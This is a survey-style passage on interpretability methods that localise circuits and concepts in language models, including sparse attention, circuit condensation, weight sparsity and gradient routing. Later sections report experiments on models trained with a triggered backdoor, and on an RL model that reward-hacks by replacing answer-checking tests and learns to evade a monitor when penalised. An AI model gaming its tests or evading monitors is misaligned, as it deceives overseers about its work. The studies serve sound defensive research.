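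The figures also depend on the length of the texts. A text of 64 tokens has 2,080 pairs in which a token can attend to itself or an earlier token. If the percentages refer to such pairs, 0.22% is fewer than five links per head, or one for every 14 tokens. The same calculation for OLMo gives slightly more than one link per token, about 16 times as many as for GPT-2, although the two percentages look similar. Training only on 64-token texts also does nothing to preserve links that reach further back, and GPT-2 can normally process 1,024 tokens.

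In a preliminary test on longer texts, Draye and colleagues trained a sparse version of Llama 3.2 1B with a window of 8,192 tokens. About 0.4% of its links stayed active, and the model found facts hidden in long texts about as often as a dense version with the same additional training (91.9% against 91.8% on one test, 92.2% against 92.5% on another). Sparse attention can therefore work on longer texts, but Draye and colleagues did not examine circuits in this test.

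### Circuits in the sparse models

Draye and colleagues tested whether the sparse models were easier to interpret by ranking components by the effect of replacing each one. They then counted how many they had to keep to preserve 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. For the task of copying the next letter of a repeated string, the original GPT-2 needed 61 attention heads and the sparse version needed 9. Most of the nine had the clean pattern of an induction head, with each token attending to a single earlier one.

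The other tasks included IOI, completing a date range with a later year, and filling in an argument name in a Python function's documentation. Across tasks and models, the sparse circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links between tokens.

The large reduction in links follows partly from the method. Training had already closed more than 99% of them, so few were left for a circuit to include. The smaller reduction in heads is better evidence, because the training objective doesn't include the number of heads. Draye and colleagues tried both zero and mean ablation on each model and reported whichever gave the smaller circuit. This may also have helped the sparse models, because most of their links are normally at zero, while zero is an unnatural value for most parts of a dense model.

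They also studied how features influence one another, using a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder. It replaces the MLP layers and expresses their outputs as sums of features. Influence between features at different tokens must pass through attention heads, and in dense models dozens of heads may carry it. With the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads of the sparse GPT-2 carried 80% of the influence of the "large" features on the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original. Over ten such analyses, 90% of the influence between two features passed through 3.4 times fewer heads on average, and the computing time fell from hours to minutes.

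Draye and colleagues take their results to suggest that much of the computation in attention is redundant. The results show that GPT-2 can learn to predict text almost as well with very few links. But it had 1.2 million training steps and could change all its weights, so it may have found new ways of doing the same tasks. The same problem arises when researchers delete layers and then train adapters to repair the damage.

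Their own comparison of the two GPT-2 models supports the same conclusion. On IOI and the date task, the most important heads of the sparse and the original model overlapped by 40–50%. How far this exceeds chance depends on how many heads were compared, since two random sets of 15 of GPT-2's 144 heads share about 10%, and two random sets of 60 share about 42%. Individual links overlapped by only 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for randomly matched heads. Draye and colleagues say they do not aim to preserve the original circuit, and they describe the result as a new organisation of the computation. A circuit from the sparse GPT-2 is therefore weak evidence about how the original GPT-2 performs the task.

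### Circuit Condensation, step by step

*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) describes a method that stays closer to the original model. It targets one behaviour and trains only a low-rank adapter, leaving the original weights fixed. It cuts edges between components but not links between tokens.

In GPT-2, the possible senders are the token embedding, 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers. Each can feed any later attention or MLP layer and the output, which gives 2,041 edges. All the heads in a layer share one input in this graph. Chen and colleagues divided the same model into about 32,500 edges when they searched for alternative IOI circuits, so the two studies' circuit sizes aren't comparable.

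The procedure begins with every edge open and repeats four steps.

1. Rank the remaining edges with EAP-IG.
2. Cut the 30% with the lowest scores. A cut edge carries the activation from a corrupted prompt instead of the clean one.
3. Train the adapter for up to 500 steps, so that the model with the cut edges gives the same output probabilities as the original on clean prompts.
4. Test the result on held-out data. If it passes, keep the cut. If it fails, go back to the last accepted state and try a cut half as large, down to a minimum of 5%.

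To pass, the circuit must stay within five percentage points of the full model's accuracy. With all its edges open, the adapted model must also stay within five points, and its perplexity on 320 other prompts may rise by no more than 5%.

For GPT-2, the first three cuts of 30% reduce 2,041 edges to about 1,429, then 1,000, then 700. Ten accepted cuts leave about 58 edges (2,041 × 0.7¹⁰). The actual IOI circuits in GPT-2 had 54 to 71 edges, with a median of 58.

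The third step uses the original model's output probabilities because training on correct answers would let the adapter relearn the task in any way still available. Matching probabilities requires the circuit to reproduce the original's uncertainty and mistakes too. This still constrains only the outputs, so the adapter can produce them in a new way.

Senthil Kumar tested the method on four tasks with eight models of up to 4 billion parameters, giving 32 settings. The tasks were IOI, repeated text, Python documentation, and subject–verb agreement with a distracting noun in between, as in "The keys to the cabinet are". The condensed circuits were smaller than the circuits EAP-IG found in the unchanged models in 30 of the 32 settings, by a factor of 8.1 on average. Both methods were allowed the same loss of accuracy.

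The factor varied widely between tasks, from about 18 for IOI and repeated text to 5.1 for agreement and 2.7 for documentation. On the documentation task, accuracy was often still perfect when the limit on perplexity stopped the cutting, so those circuits might have shrunk further if the limit had allowed more damage to the rest of the model. In one of the two exceptions, Qwen3-0.6B needed 1,877 edges after condensation, up from 798.

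### Which parts of the procedure matter

A smaller circuit could come from a better search rather than a change in the model, so Senthil Kumar reran the procedure, changing one part at a time.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep all weights fixed | Larger circuits in 29 of 32 settings, 7.4 times larger on average |
| Fine-tune on the task in the usual way, then run EAP-IG | Circuits 4.7 times larger on average |
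| Train the adapter without cutting any edges | Importance stays spread over about as many edges as before |
| Cut edges in random order | Circuits typically 50 times larger |
| Cut to the final size in five stages | 45% accuracy for circuits of 16 edges or fewer, compared with 96.5% |
| Cut to the final size in one stage | 2.6% accuracy for the same circuits |

Most of the reduction comes from changing the weights, as the first row shows. Ordinary fine-tuning also shrank circuits to about half their original size, but it raised perplexity on the other prompts by 37%. Gradual cutting matters mainly for the smallest circuits. Above 200 edges, five stages did as well as the full procedure.

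Condensing one behaviour usually had no effect on the others. After the model was trained on IOI, an EAP-IG search found IOI circuits 16 times smaller than in the original. The typical circuit size for the other three behaviours stayed the same, whichever behaviour Senthil Kumar condensed. Some individual measurements changed, mostly for agreement, where accuracy rises and falls irregularly as edges are removed.

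This makes the method precise but limits its use. The rest of the model remains as hard to interpret as before, and each new behaviour requires its own training run. The median run took about three hours, and runs on the largest model took up to 17.5 hours. It is not yet known whether one model can hold many condensed behaviours at once. Sparse attention training changes the whole model in one run, but moves it further from the original.

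The size of the circuit depends a lot on the procedure. In a different experiment, Senthil Kumar trained the adapter together with an adjustable switch for every edge, without rounds of cutting. In 20 of the 32 settings, no configuration passed the accuracy and perplexity tests. In five of the other 12, the resulting circuit had fewer edges than the condensed circuit. For IOI in GPT-2, it had 5 edges instead of 58.

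GPT-2 can thus learn to perform IOI through five edges. The 58 edges are where one procedure stopped, and there is no reason to treat them as the true core of the behaviour. Most settings had only five trial configurations, so a wider search might find even smaller circuits.

### Testing every subset and every pair

Testing every subset of a circuit's edges is possible only when the circuit is small. A circuit of 10 edges has 1,024 subsets, while one of 58 has about 3 × 10¹⁷. Senthil Kumar ran this test on the 19 circuits with at most 13 edges. In 11 of them, no smaller subset was accurate enough. Seven were still accurate enough without one to three of their edges, and the last needed only 3 of its 12.

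This is a much stronger check than circuits normally receive, since the smallest comparable circuit from an unchanged model had 68 edges. However, judging by the sizes Senthil Kumar reports, 17 of the 19 circuits came from the two Gemma models, and none came from GPT-2 or the Qwen models. The limit on perplexity rarely stopped the cutting in Gemma, because training the adapter improved Gemma's perplexity on the test prompts. It is too early to say that condensation generally makes circuits small enough to check exhaustively.

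Removing a whole condensed circuit from the adapted model destroyed the behaviour. On IOI, accuracy fell from 99% to 52%, where guessing gives 50%, while removing the same number of random edges left it at 98%. On repeated text and documentation, accuracy fell to zero. The circuits therefore pass the basic test of completeness. Some circuits in unchanged models also pass, such as the animacy circuits that Punzo and colleagues disabled by removing 20 edges, so the result doesn't show that training eliminated any alternatives.

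In the typical IOI circuit, however, only 15% of the edges lowered accuracy by five points or more when removed alone. For circuits of eight edges or fewer, the median share was 100%, though some of these circuits also had edges whose removal lowered accuracy by less than that. The remaining edges of the larger circuits may each contribute a little, or they may substitute for one another, in which case the condensed circuit is still partly redundant.

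The tests on pairs favour the first explanation, though not decisively. If two edges are interchangeable, removing both should do more damage than the sum of their separate effects. In 87% of the pairs with strong interactions, removing both did less damage than that sum, as it would if the edges were steps in a chain. But this also happens when the first removal uses up most of the margin between the right and wrong answers, leaving little for the second to reduce. Any backups would be among the other 13%, which would be worth examining one by one.

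### Whether the tuned model explains the original

The main objection to both methods is that the tuned model is a different model from the original. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, lists sparse attention training under "interpretability by design", next to methods that train weight-sparse models. On that view, the tuned model has simple circuits because it was trained to have them. Researchers who want to use those circuits to understand the original model need evidence that the two models work alike.

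Senthil Kumar offers three kinds of evidence. One is that the condensed circuit chose the same answer as the original model on 96.5% of test prompts in the median run. This agreement is weak evidence on easy tasks, where both usually get the answer right. On IOI prompts, for example, median accuracy was 99.6% for the original models and 97.8% for the condensed circuits. At those rates, the two must agree on at least 97.4% of prompts, however differently they work.

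Subject–verb agreement is a more informative test, because the original models make mistakes on about a quarter of the prompts. In an earlier version of the experiment, which treated each attention layer as a single component, the circuit and the original model gave the same answer on 74% to 95% of these prompts, depending on the model. Two models that made mistakes independently at this rate would agree on about 64%. The circuits therefore share many of the original models' mistakes, but some also make a good number of their own.

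The second piece of evidence is that the condensed circuit overlaps with one found in the original model. Senthil Kumar ran EAP-IG on the original model and selected a circuit by the same accuracy rule. In the median setting, this circuit contained every edge of the condensed one, compared with 8% for a random set of edges of the same size. Some of this overlap is expected because the condensing procedure discards edges by the same score. The first cut uses the original model's scores, since the adapter hasn't changed anything yet, and an edge discarded then can't return. Later rounds rank the edges again after training, so they could have kept edges with middling scores in the original, but they mostly didn't. In the median setting, the condensed edges all came from the top 13% of the original ranking.

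The third test was to predict the original model's mistakes. A circuit scores one answer above the others by some margin, and a small margin may indicate that the original model gets the prompt wrong. Senthil Kumar measured how well the margin predicts mistakes by the probability that a randomly chosen mistake has a smaller margin than a randomly chosen correct answer, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The condensed circuits scored 0.894, compared with 0.645 for circuits of the same size from the unchanged models. They did better in 10 of the 11 settings with enough mistakes to test, all of which involved agreement or repeated text. Larger circuits from the unchanged models reached 0.981 but used up to 500 times as many edges.

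A circuit that predicts mistakes could be useful whatever its mechanism. But the adapter was trained to copy the original model's output probabilities, and a good copy will reproduce the original's uncertainty and mistakes even if it computes them differently. Training a small unrelated network on the same outputs and scoring its predictions would show how much of the 0.894 score comes from copying alone.

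IOI is the only task with a known mechanism to compare against. The condensed circuit in GPT-2 had 24 heads, including 17 of the 26 in the circuit that Wang and colleagues described. A random choice of 24 heads would include about four of the 26. The EAP-IG circuit of similar accuracy from the original model had 61 heads, including 25 of the 26. So condensation removed most of the heads without a known role, but the condensed circuit also lacks nine of the 26 heads with one. It kept all three name movers and five of the eight backup name movers, but none of the previous-token heads.

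The condensed circuit may leave out the previous-token heads because it favors one of two duplicate mechanisms. Without these heads, it probably relies less on the induction heads and more on the duplicate-token heads, which produce the same signal. If so, the circuit correctly shows one way GPT-2 solves the task but omits another.

Senthil Kumar also tested whether the heads play their published roles. S-inhibition heads signal which name to avoid, so replacing this signal with the one for the other name should flip the answer. It flipped in 93.0% of cases in the condensed circuit, 73.5% in the larger circuit from the original weights and 64.5% in the full original model. Senthil Kumar notes that the difference in circuit size may explain some of the gap.

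These figures support both sides. The tuned model follows the published algorithm closely, as someone who wants a readable model would hope. The original follows it less closely, presumably because parts of GPT-2 outside the intervention still supply the old signal. Someone who studied only the condensed circuit would therefore overestimate how well the algorithm explains the original GPT-2.

The evidence supports using a condensed circuit as a shortlist of edges to test in the original model, but not as a substitute for those tests. When Senthil Kumar reduced the EAP-IG circuit in the original GPT-2 to the size of the condensed one, the reduced circuit did no better than guessing for two of three random seeds, so at least part of the condensed circuit's ability comes from the new weights.

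### Redundancy removed or bypassed

Training may produce a small circuit by disabling the spare copies, by leaving them in place and strengthening one route until it is enough by itself, or by moving their work into the remaining components. Counting the circuit's edges doesn't distinguish between these, because an OR gate needs only one sender, however many others there are.

In sparse attention, a closed gate blocks its link for that input, so no spare copy can reach another token through it. Several heads can still do the same job through open links, and the use of nine heads to copy a letter suggests that some do.

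Circuit Condensation cuts edges only while researchers run the circuit. When the adapted model runs normally, all its edges are active, and the three backup name mover heads missing from the circuit still add their outputs to the residual stream. Their absence from the circuit shows that the circuit can work without them. The ranking would tend to discard them anyway, because backup heads contribute little until the heads they replace are removed.

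Removing the whole circuit also can't show whether the training removed the redundancy or only bypassed it, because the backups depend on the S-inhibition heads, which are removed too. The backups would therefore fail even if they were intact. A better test would be to repeat the experiment of Gong and colleagues on the adapted model with every edge open, ablating only the name movers and measuring whether the backups respond. If they respond as strongly as in the original GPT-2, the training has bypassed the redundancy, and if they no longer respond, it has removed it.

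Some of the computation has probably moved into the remaining components. The adapter changes weights in every layer and adds about 1.9% to GPT-2's parameters, but edge counts don't measure these changes or the computation inside a head or an MLP layer. The adapter can't perform the task by itself, since accuracy falls to chance when every edge is closed. It also depends on particular heads, because replacing the heads that feed the output with others from the same layers lowered accuracy to chance in 30 of the 32 circuits. Training may have given these heads computation that many others used to share. If so, each of the remaining edges would be harder to interpret.

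The adapted models also lost some general ability. Their perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by a median of 9%, and by about 70% in the worst case. Their accuracy in predicting the last word of a passage fell by five to seven points. The 5% limit did not prevent this because it applied to a different set of prompts, many of which resembled the target tasks. More than half of the settings would have exceeded the limit if it had been applied to the Wikipedia text.

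One explanation is that components that are redundant for IOI have other uses, as Chen, Cao and colleagues argued for neurons that store the same fact. Another is that training an adapter on a narrow set of prompts does some damage regardless of its effect on redundancy. Training the adapter for equally long with no edges cut, then measuring perplexity on the same text, would distinguish the two explanations.

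The circuits are fairly stable across random seeds. Two runs shared a median of 53% of their combined edges for IOI and 83% for repeated text. So the method finds a behaviour in roughly the same location each time, at least for one model and one procedure. The circuits are less robust to a change of ablation method, and some of the documentation circuits scored zero when mean activations replaced the corrupted ones. No other group seems to have published a replication yet.

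### Fitting the model to the tool

Other recent methods also change a model to make it easier to study, but they aim at features instead of circuits. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), an early example, trained adapters in the layers after an autoencoder. Replacing a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction normally makes a language model's predictions worse, and the adapters reduced this effect, most of all in larger models.

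Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, used the same idea to reduce overlap between features. They trained a sparse autoencoder with a penalty on the overlap between its decoder directions. Then they fixed those directions, placed the autoencoder in the middle of Gemma 2 2B and trained adapters around it. The autoencoder has 65,536 decoder directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions, so they can't all be at right angles. Even in the best arrangement, two directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, which is small enough for most purposes.

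Accuracy on school mathematics did not fall. In one example, Miller and colleagues swapped the feature for the name "Mike" for one for the prefix "aqua", and the model wrote about "Aquaman" and still solved the problem correctly. The penalty made such interventions more isolated but left the features' interpretability scores about the same, so a feature can become easier to change without becoming easier to understand.

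*Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations* (2026) reserves some positions in the residual stream of Phi-3-Mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, as flags for chosen concepts. Training teaches the model to set and use these flags. Each chosen concept then has a known location, but if the model's earlier representation of it remains, the flag only adds another copy. Ablating the flag and testing whether the model still uses the concept would show whether another copy remains.

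Two methods from the second half of 2026 largely avoid the objection that the interpreted model is different from the original. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) rewrites each existing weight matrix W as a product of two sparse matrices, W ≈ AB, and treats the coordinates between them as the units of a circuit. This doesn't require training a separate network to imitate the model. However, the product only approximates W, and replacing all the attention and MLP matrices at once requires some fine-tuning of the new values.

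Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, apply sparsity to new behaviour as a model learns it. An ordinary low-rank adapter adds BAx to a layer's output, where x is the input. For any invertible matrix M, replacing B with BM⁻¹ and A with MA gives exactly the same result, so the units between A and B have no fixed meaning. Bushnaq and colleagues described the same freedom for attention heads. TopKLoRA computes ReLU(Ax), keeps only the k largest entries and then multiplies by B. This removes nearly all of the freedom, and each remaining unit adds a fixed direction under a fixed condition.

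As a test, they trained three models to follow instructions but to answer with a hateful phrase whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. They then looked for the smallest set of adapter units whose removal eliminated the phrase on every verification prompt and which, with the rest of the adapter switched off, still produced it as reliably as before. The resulting circuits were up to ten times smaller than in ordinary adapters, where they took up at least half of the adapter. Removing them eliminated the phrase on at least 99.9% of new prompts with the trigger. After the removal, models whose adapter covered several layers still followed instructions about as well as models that had never learned the phrase.

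Here researchers want to explain the tuned model itself, so they don't have to show that it resembles an earlier one. But the method applies only to what the adapter learns. The knowledge from the model's main training stays in the original weights, which the search for circuits does not cover.

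## Training a network from the start so that concepts stay in known places

A network with random weights has not learned anything, so developers can influence where a concept will form before any copies of it exist. Weight-sparse training limits the number of connections in the network. Gradient routing restricts which weights each training example can change, and concept anchoring pulls a concept towards a direction chosen in advance. Researchers still have to check, with all three methods, whether the concept has also formed outside its intended place.

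### Holding most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while keeping nearly all the weights at zero. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The number they kept fell gradually over the first half of training, and in the sparsest models about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero at the end. Gradients still reached the zeroed weights, so a connection could return if it became useful.

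Weight sparsity discourages extra copies of a concept because each copy needs its own connections, and when the number of connections is fixed, these must come from something else. Weight decay doesn't discourage copies for ReLU neurons. Weight sparsity still doesn't determine where a concept goes, so researchers have to search for it.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quote. For each task, they trained a mask to keep as few nodes as possible at a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% on the right answer. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads or writes one coordinate of the residual stream. They replaced each deleted node's activation with its average, and measured the circuit's size by counting the nonzero weights between the remaining nodes.

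By this measure, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in a dense model with a similar loss on ordinary code. Part of the difference arises because most of the sparse model's weights are zero. If a circuit keeps ten neurons that read from ten coordinates, a dense model has 100 edges between them, whether or not each one matters, while a sparse model has only the few whose weights training left nonzero.

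The circuits are better evidence. In the circuit for closing strings, one neuron detects an opening quote, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single quotes. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the quote and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

Another circuit counts how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average, and found that the complete model failed to close long nested lists correctly. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. The prediction comes close to meeting the standard of Sharkey and colleagues, who ask whether knowledge of a mechanism can predict behaviour on new inputs.

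### Spare copies in a sparse model

When Gao and colleagues ablated a task's circuit and left the rest of the network intact, performance on the task fell sharply. As with the animacy circuits, this result is evidence against a fully separate second circuit, but not against redundancy in later layers.

Some redundancy survives in the bracket-counting circuit. Two successive attention layers write the bracket count to the same coordinate of the residual stream. One head in the second layer repeats the first layer's computation, and another copies the first layer's result. Zeroing the second layer's contribution raised the model's loss on ordinary code by 0.004. Replacing it with a rescaled version of the first layer's output raised the loss by only 0.0007, so the second layer mostly amplifies the first layer's signal.

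Gao and colleagues removed this layer by hand and scaled up the first layer to compensate. Their simplified circuit uses 6 channels, which have 283 connections to the rest of the network. The 11 attention channels and 48 neurons they left out have another 1,217. Anyone deleting the bracket count from the model would have to deal with those channels and neurons as well.

A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines single weights, including those of a coding model from Gao and colleagues. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights are individually interpretable, far more than in dense models. But one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, so explaining a weight doesn't tie a concept to a single location.

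### Bridges to an existing dense model

Sparse models need far more computation than equally capable dense ones, so Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with bridges, which translate between the two models' activations before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder that converts the dense model's activations to the sparse model's, and a decoder that does the reverse.

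Training rewards accurate translation. It also rewards hybrid runs, which start in one model and switch to the other at a single point, for matching the dense model's predictions. This pushes the two models to do similar work at the same depth.

In one test, Gao and colleagues gave both models a string that opened with a double quote. They changed the sparse model's quote-type channel to its value for a single quote, then used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. In a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, the effect was weaker.

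The researchers chose both channels by hand and describe the results as preliminary. As with editing facts, the tests show that a direction can change the dense model's answer, but not that the dense model uses the same circuit as the sparse model to compute it. Like a sparse autoencoder, a bridge receives only the sum of the heads' outputs, so it can't show how many heads supply the quote type. Ablating the dense components that correspond to the sparse circuit would be a more direct test.

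### Choosing which weights an example can change

Ordinary training lets every example change every weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, instead gave each example a mask that blocks some of its gradients. For an activation a and a mask value m, the network uses

m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but passes no gradient back. The result is always a, so the mask doesn't change the network's output. If m = 0, the weights that produced a learn nothing from that example through this activation.

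The first experiment used an autoencoder that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. Images of digits 0–4 could train only the first 16 numbers, and images of digits 5–9 only the other 16. A penalty on the size of the code encouraged each half to specialise. This matters because features learned from one set of digits also work for the other. An autoencoder trained on only half of the digits could still reconstruct the rest fairly well.

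To look for second copies, Cloud and colleagues trained new decoders, each using only one half of the code. The decoder for the second half reconstructed 5–9 but produced nearly the same blur for every digit from 0 to 4. These decoders were three-layer networks, so they could have used information that a linear probe can't detect. This is one of the most direct checks for a second copy in these studies, though the network was very small.

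They also trained a language model with 303 million parameters in which the token "California" could update only one coordinate of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. After training, the output tokens most closely aligned with that coordinate included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", even though the updates from those tokens weren't restricted. Increasing the coordinate made the model write about California. The concept can therefore be controlled from a known place, but this doesn't show that the other coordinates hold no copy of it.

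### Why unlabelled examples can end up in the same place

Cloud and colleagues call this spread to related examples "absorption". They propose that once the reserved region has learned something useful, it also helps predict unlabelled examples. This reduces the remaining error, so training pushes the rest of the network less strongly to learn the same thing.

For example, suppose the reserved region contributes r to an output, the rest of the network contributes q, and the loss is (1 − r − q)². The gradient on q has size 2(1 − r − q), which is 2 when r and q are both 0. If the region has already reached r = 0.9 while q is still 0, the gradient is only 0.2, so a copy outside the region starts to form at a tenth of the speed.

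This works only if the region is active when the network processes the unlabelled example. Cloud and colleagues compared their method with one that used separate expert layers for two sets of stories, with only one expert active at a time. Stories to be forgotten that had no label went to the general expert, which learned the unwanted material, so removing the other expert didn't help the network forget it.

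The method is less precise in a larger model. Cloud and colleagues restricted 20 virology-related tokens to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers of a model with 700 million parameters. Removing those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology texts and by 1.94 on general web text, so they evidently held much more than virology.

They then trained the model for 32 steps on general text and up to 20 steps on two biology examples. Afterward, the loss was still 0.18 above its original value on biology and 0.03 above it on general text, which correspond to increases in perplexity of about 20% and 3%. The difference suggests the model had lost some biology knowledge, but the removal was selective only after this extra training.

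### Measuring what leaks out

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) changed the method so that it blocks the gradients of the weights themselves. (The study of neuron groups, also led by a Shilov, is a separate work.) The team reserved one attention head and 64 MLP neurons in every layer and used three kinds of training data.

| Training data | Reserved weights when the model runs | Weights that learn |
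|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target subject | Active | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as other subjects | Set to zero | All other weights |
| Unlabelled | Active | All weights |

Training on the texts in the second row, with the reserved weights off, prepares the model to work without those weights. If a target text were mislabeled and put in this group, the other weights would learn a copy of the target concept. Texts with uncertain labels are therefore safer in the third group.

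The team trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target, and left some of the Spanish unlabelled. To measure how much of the unlabelled Spanish reached the other weights, they compared these models with ordinary ones trained on known amounts of Spanish. One run included 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After the team removed the reserved weights, the model's loss on Spanish matched that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of about 0.7%.

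For the largest model, with 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. Smaller models leaked more. These figures may be too low, because a model can score badly on Spanish simply by giving every Spanish word a very low probability. The researchers adjusted the output scores to correct for this in other tests, but not in the leakage test.

Relearning speed also tests whether a copy of the removed knowledge survived, because a surviving copy should let the model recover quickly. The researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, removed its biology region and then trained it on biology again. It needed 350 steps to reach the level of a model trained normally on everything. A model that had never seen articles on biology or related subjects also needed 350 steps, but a model that had lost biology through a standard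 unlearning method needed 50. Shilov and colleagues compared the first model with filtered models of equal general ability and found that part of its slow recovery may be because it was weaker in general.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the approach to several removable modules and to models with up to 5 billion parameters. They measured performance as the share of an ordinary training run that would give the same loss. In a test on children's stories, a model with its module for stories about deadlines switched off scored 0.61 on such stories. A model trained without any of them scored 0.65, because much of what helps predict one story can be learned from others. Matching a model trained without the subject is therefore a better standard than removing every trace of it.

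Roland and colleagues let data for a module also update the shared weights in 30% to 50% of batches, because stricter separation made the module less capable. Even so, their models resisted relearning virology, cybersecurity and other sensitive subjects about as well as filtered models did. The relearning test used only about 500,000 tokens, so a longer test might still reveal a difference.

*Memorization Sinks* (2025), a related work, reserves neurons for memorised examples. It gives a theoretical guarantee that, in a simplified network, such an example can change only those neurons' weights. The guarantee covers only what the labelled example teaches, so if another text contains the same fact, ordinary updates can still store a copy elsewhere in the network.

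### Routing new behaviour into an existing model

Recent work also applies gradient routing to models that are already trained. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) added two adapters to a frozen Qwen3-8B, one to keep and one to discard. They trained the adapters on arithmetic puzzles where the model could also earn the reward by cheating, for instance by replacing the test that checked its answer. An automatic monitor detected only one of three kinds of cheating, and the examples it flagged updated only the adapter to be discarded.

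With both adapters active, the model cheated in up to 38% of attempts. Without the second adapter, the rate was close to zero for all three kinds. This drop depended on the routing, because when the researchers trained both adapters on everything and then discarded one, the model still cheated about 22% of the time. When they instead penalised attempts that the monitor flagged, the model learned to cheat in a way the monitor missed, and did so in about 26% of attempts.

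Like TopKLoRA, this method controls only what the adapters learn. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tries to move existing knowledge in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many MLP blocks (the experts). It trains chosen experts on hazardous texts and the original experts on general ones, which is meant to make the original experts lose their hazardous knowledge. The attention layers and the experts that every token uses stay frozen, so hazardous knowledge stored there could survive.

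### Anchoring a concept to a direction

In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) acted on the activations instead of the gradients. They trained small autoencoders that turn a colour into four or five numbers and then rebuild it. The network scales these numbers into a vector z of length 1. The training loss is the reconstruction error plus up to three kinds of term.

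- The anchor term, 1 − z·v, pulls examples labelled red towards a chosen direction v, here the first coordinate.
- The separation term averages (zᵢ·zⱼ)¹⁰⁰ over pairs of examples. At a cosine of 0.99 a pair adds 0.37, and at 0.9 only 0.00003, so the term affects only colours that are almost on top of each other.
- The repelling terms, including max(0, z·v), push every example away from the direction reserved for red. They are strong early in training and weaken later, so that the anchor can pull red into the cleared space.

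Only about 83 of 96,064 training examples had a red label, and some labels were deliberately unreliable. The researchers then removed red in two ways. Suppression subtracts the part of z along v while the network runs, and weight deletion permanently zeroes the weights into and out of the first coordinate. The table gives the rise in reconstruction error for one selected model of each design.

| Colour | Anchor only, suppression | Anchor only, deletion | With repulsion, suppression | With repulsion, deletion |
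|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey, white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Without repulsion, cyan also used red's coordinate and lost it when the researchers deleted the weights. Cyan survived in the design with repulsion, but that design also had a fifth coordinate and a deeper network, so the extra capacity may have helped.

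The repelling terms keep other colours out of red's place, but red could still be represented elsewhere as well. The fixed length of z does more to prevent copies. If red lies exactly along the first coordinate, that coordinate is 1 and all the others must be 0, so z can't contain a second copy of red.

In practice the alignment may be imperfect. Suppose red's code is roughly (0.99, 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0). After the first value is deleted, the network rescales the rest to length 1, giving about (0, 0.71, 0.71, 0, 0), so the small values become large. The original decoder can't use them to rebuild red. Its error is 0.34, close to the 1/3 expected from a random colour. A new decoder might still recognise red, unless another colour has the same code. Training one, as Cloud and colleagues did for digits, would show whether it can.

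All the information in these autoencoders also passes through the same four or five numbers. In a transformer, a concept could bypass its anchor through the residual stream or reach a later token through attention. Nobody appears to have published a test of concept anchoring on a transformer. The California experiment comes closest, but it masked gradients and didn't reserve the coordinate for one concept.

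### Localist language models

Localist models represent a concept in dedicated units instead of a pattern across many. Two preprints by one author apply the name to language models, but the training they describe controls how widely attention spreads over the text. The first, *First Experiments with Localist Language Models* (Diederich, 2025), trained a two-layer model with a penalty meant to keep attention within blocks of five tokens. Attention entropy fell from 7.18 to 5.36 bits, which is like spreading attention evenly over 41 tokens instead of 145, still far more than the five in a block.

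The reported accuracy of 84.7% at predicting the next word is implausibly high for such a small model, so it needs an independent check before anyone relies on it. The second preprint, *Progressive Localisation in Localist LLMs* (Diederich, 2025), fine-tuned GPT-2 on the author's own book. The best version with the penalty had a perplexity of 7.87, compared with 7.57 without it. The two versions also had almost the same attention entropy (2.43 and 2.42 bits), so performance may have dropped only slightly because the penalty changed little. Neither result shows where the model stores a concept or whether it stores a second copy.

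### What a known location costs

Weight sparsity requires by far the most computation of these methods. Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both in training and in use. Processors multiply solid blocks of numbers efficiently and gain little from scattered zeros. Increasing a model's total size while holding the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both its ability and its circuits, but the researchers have not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

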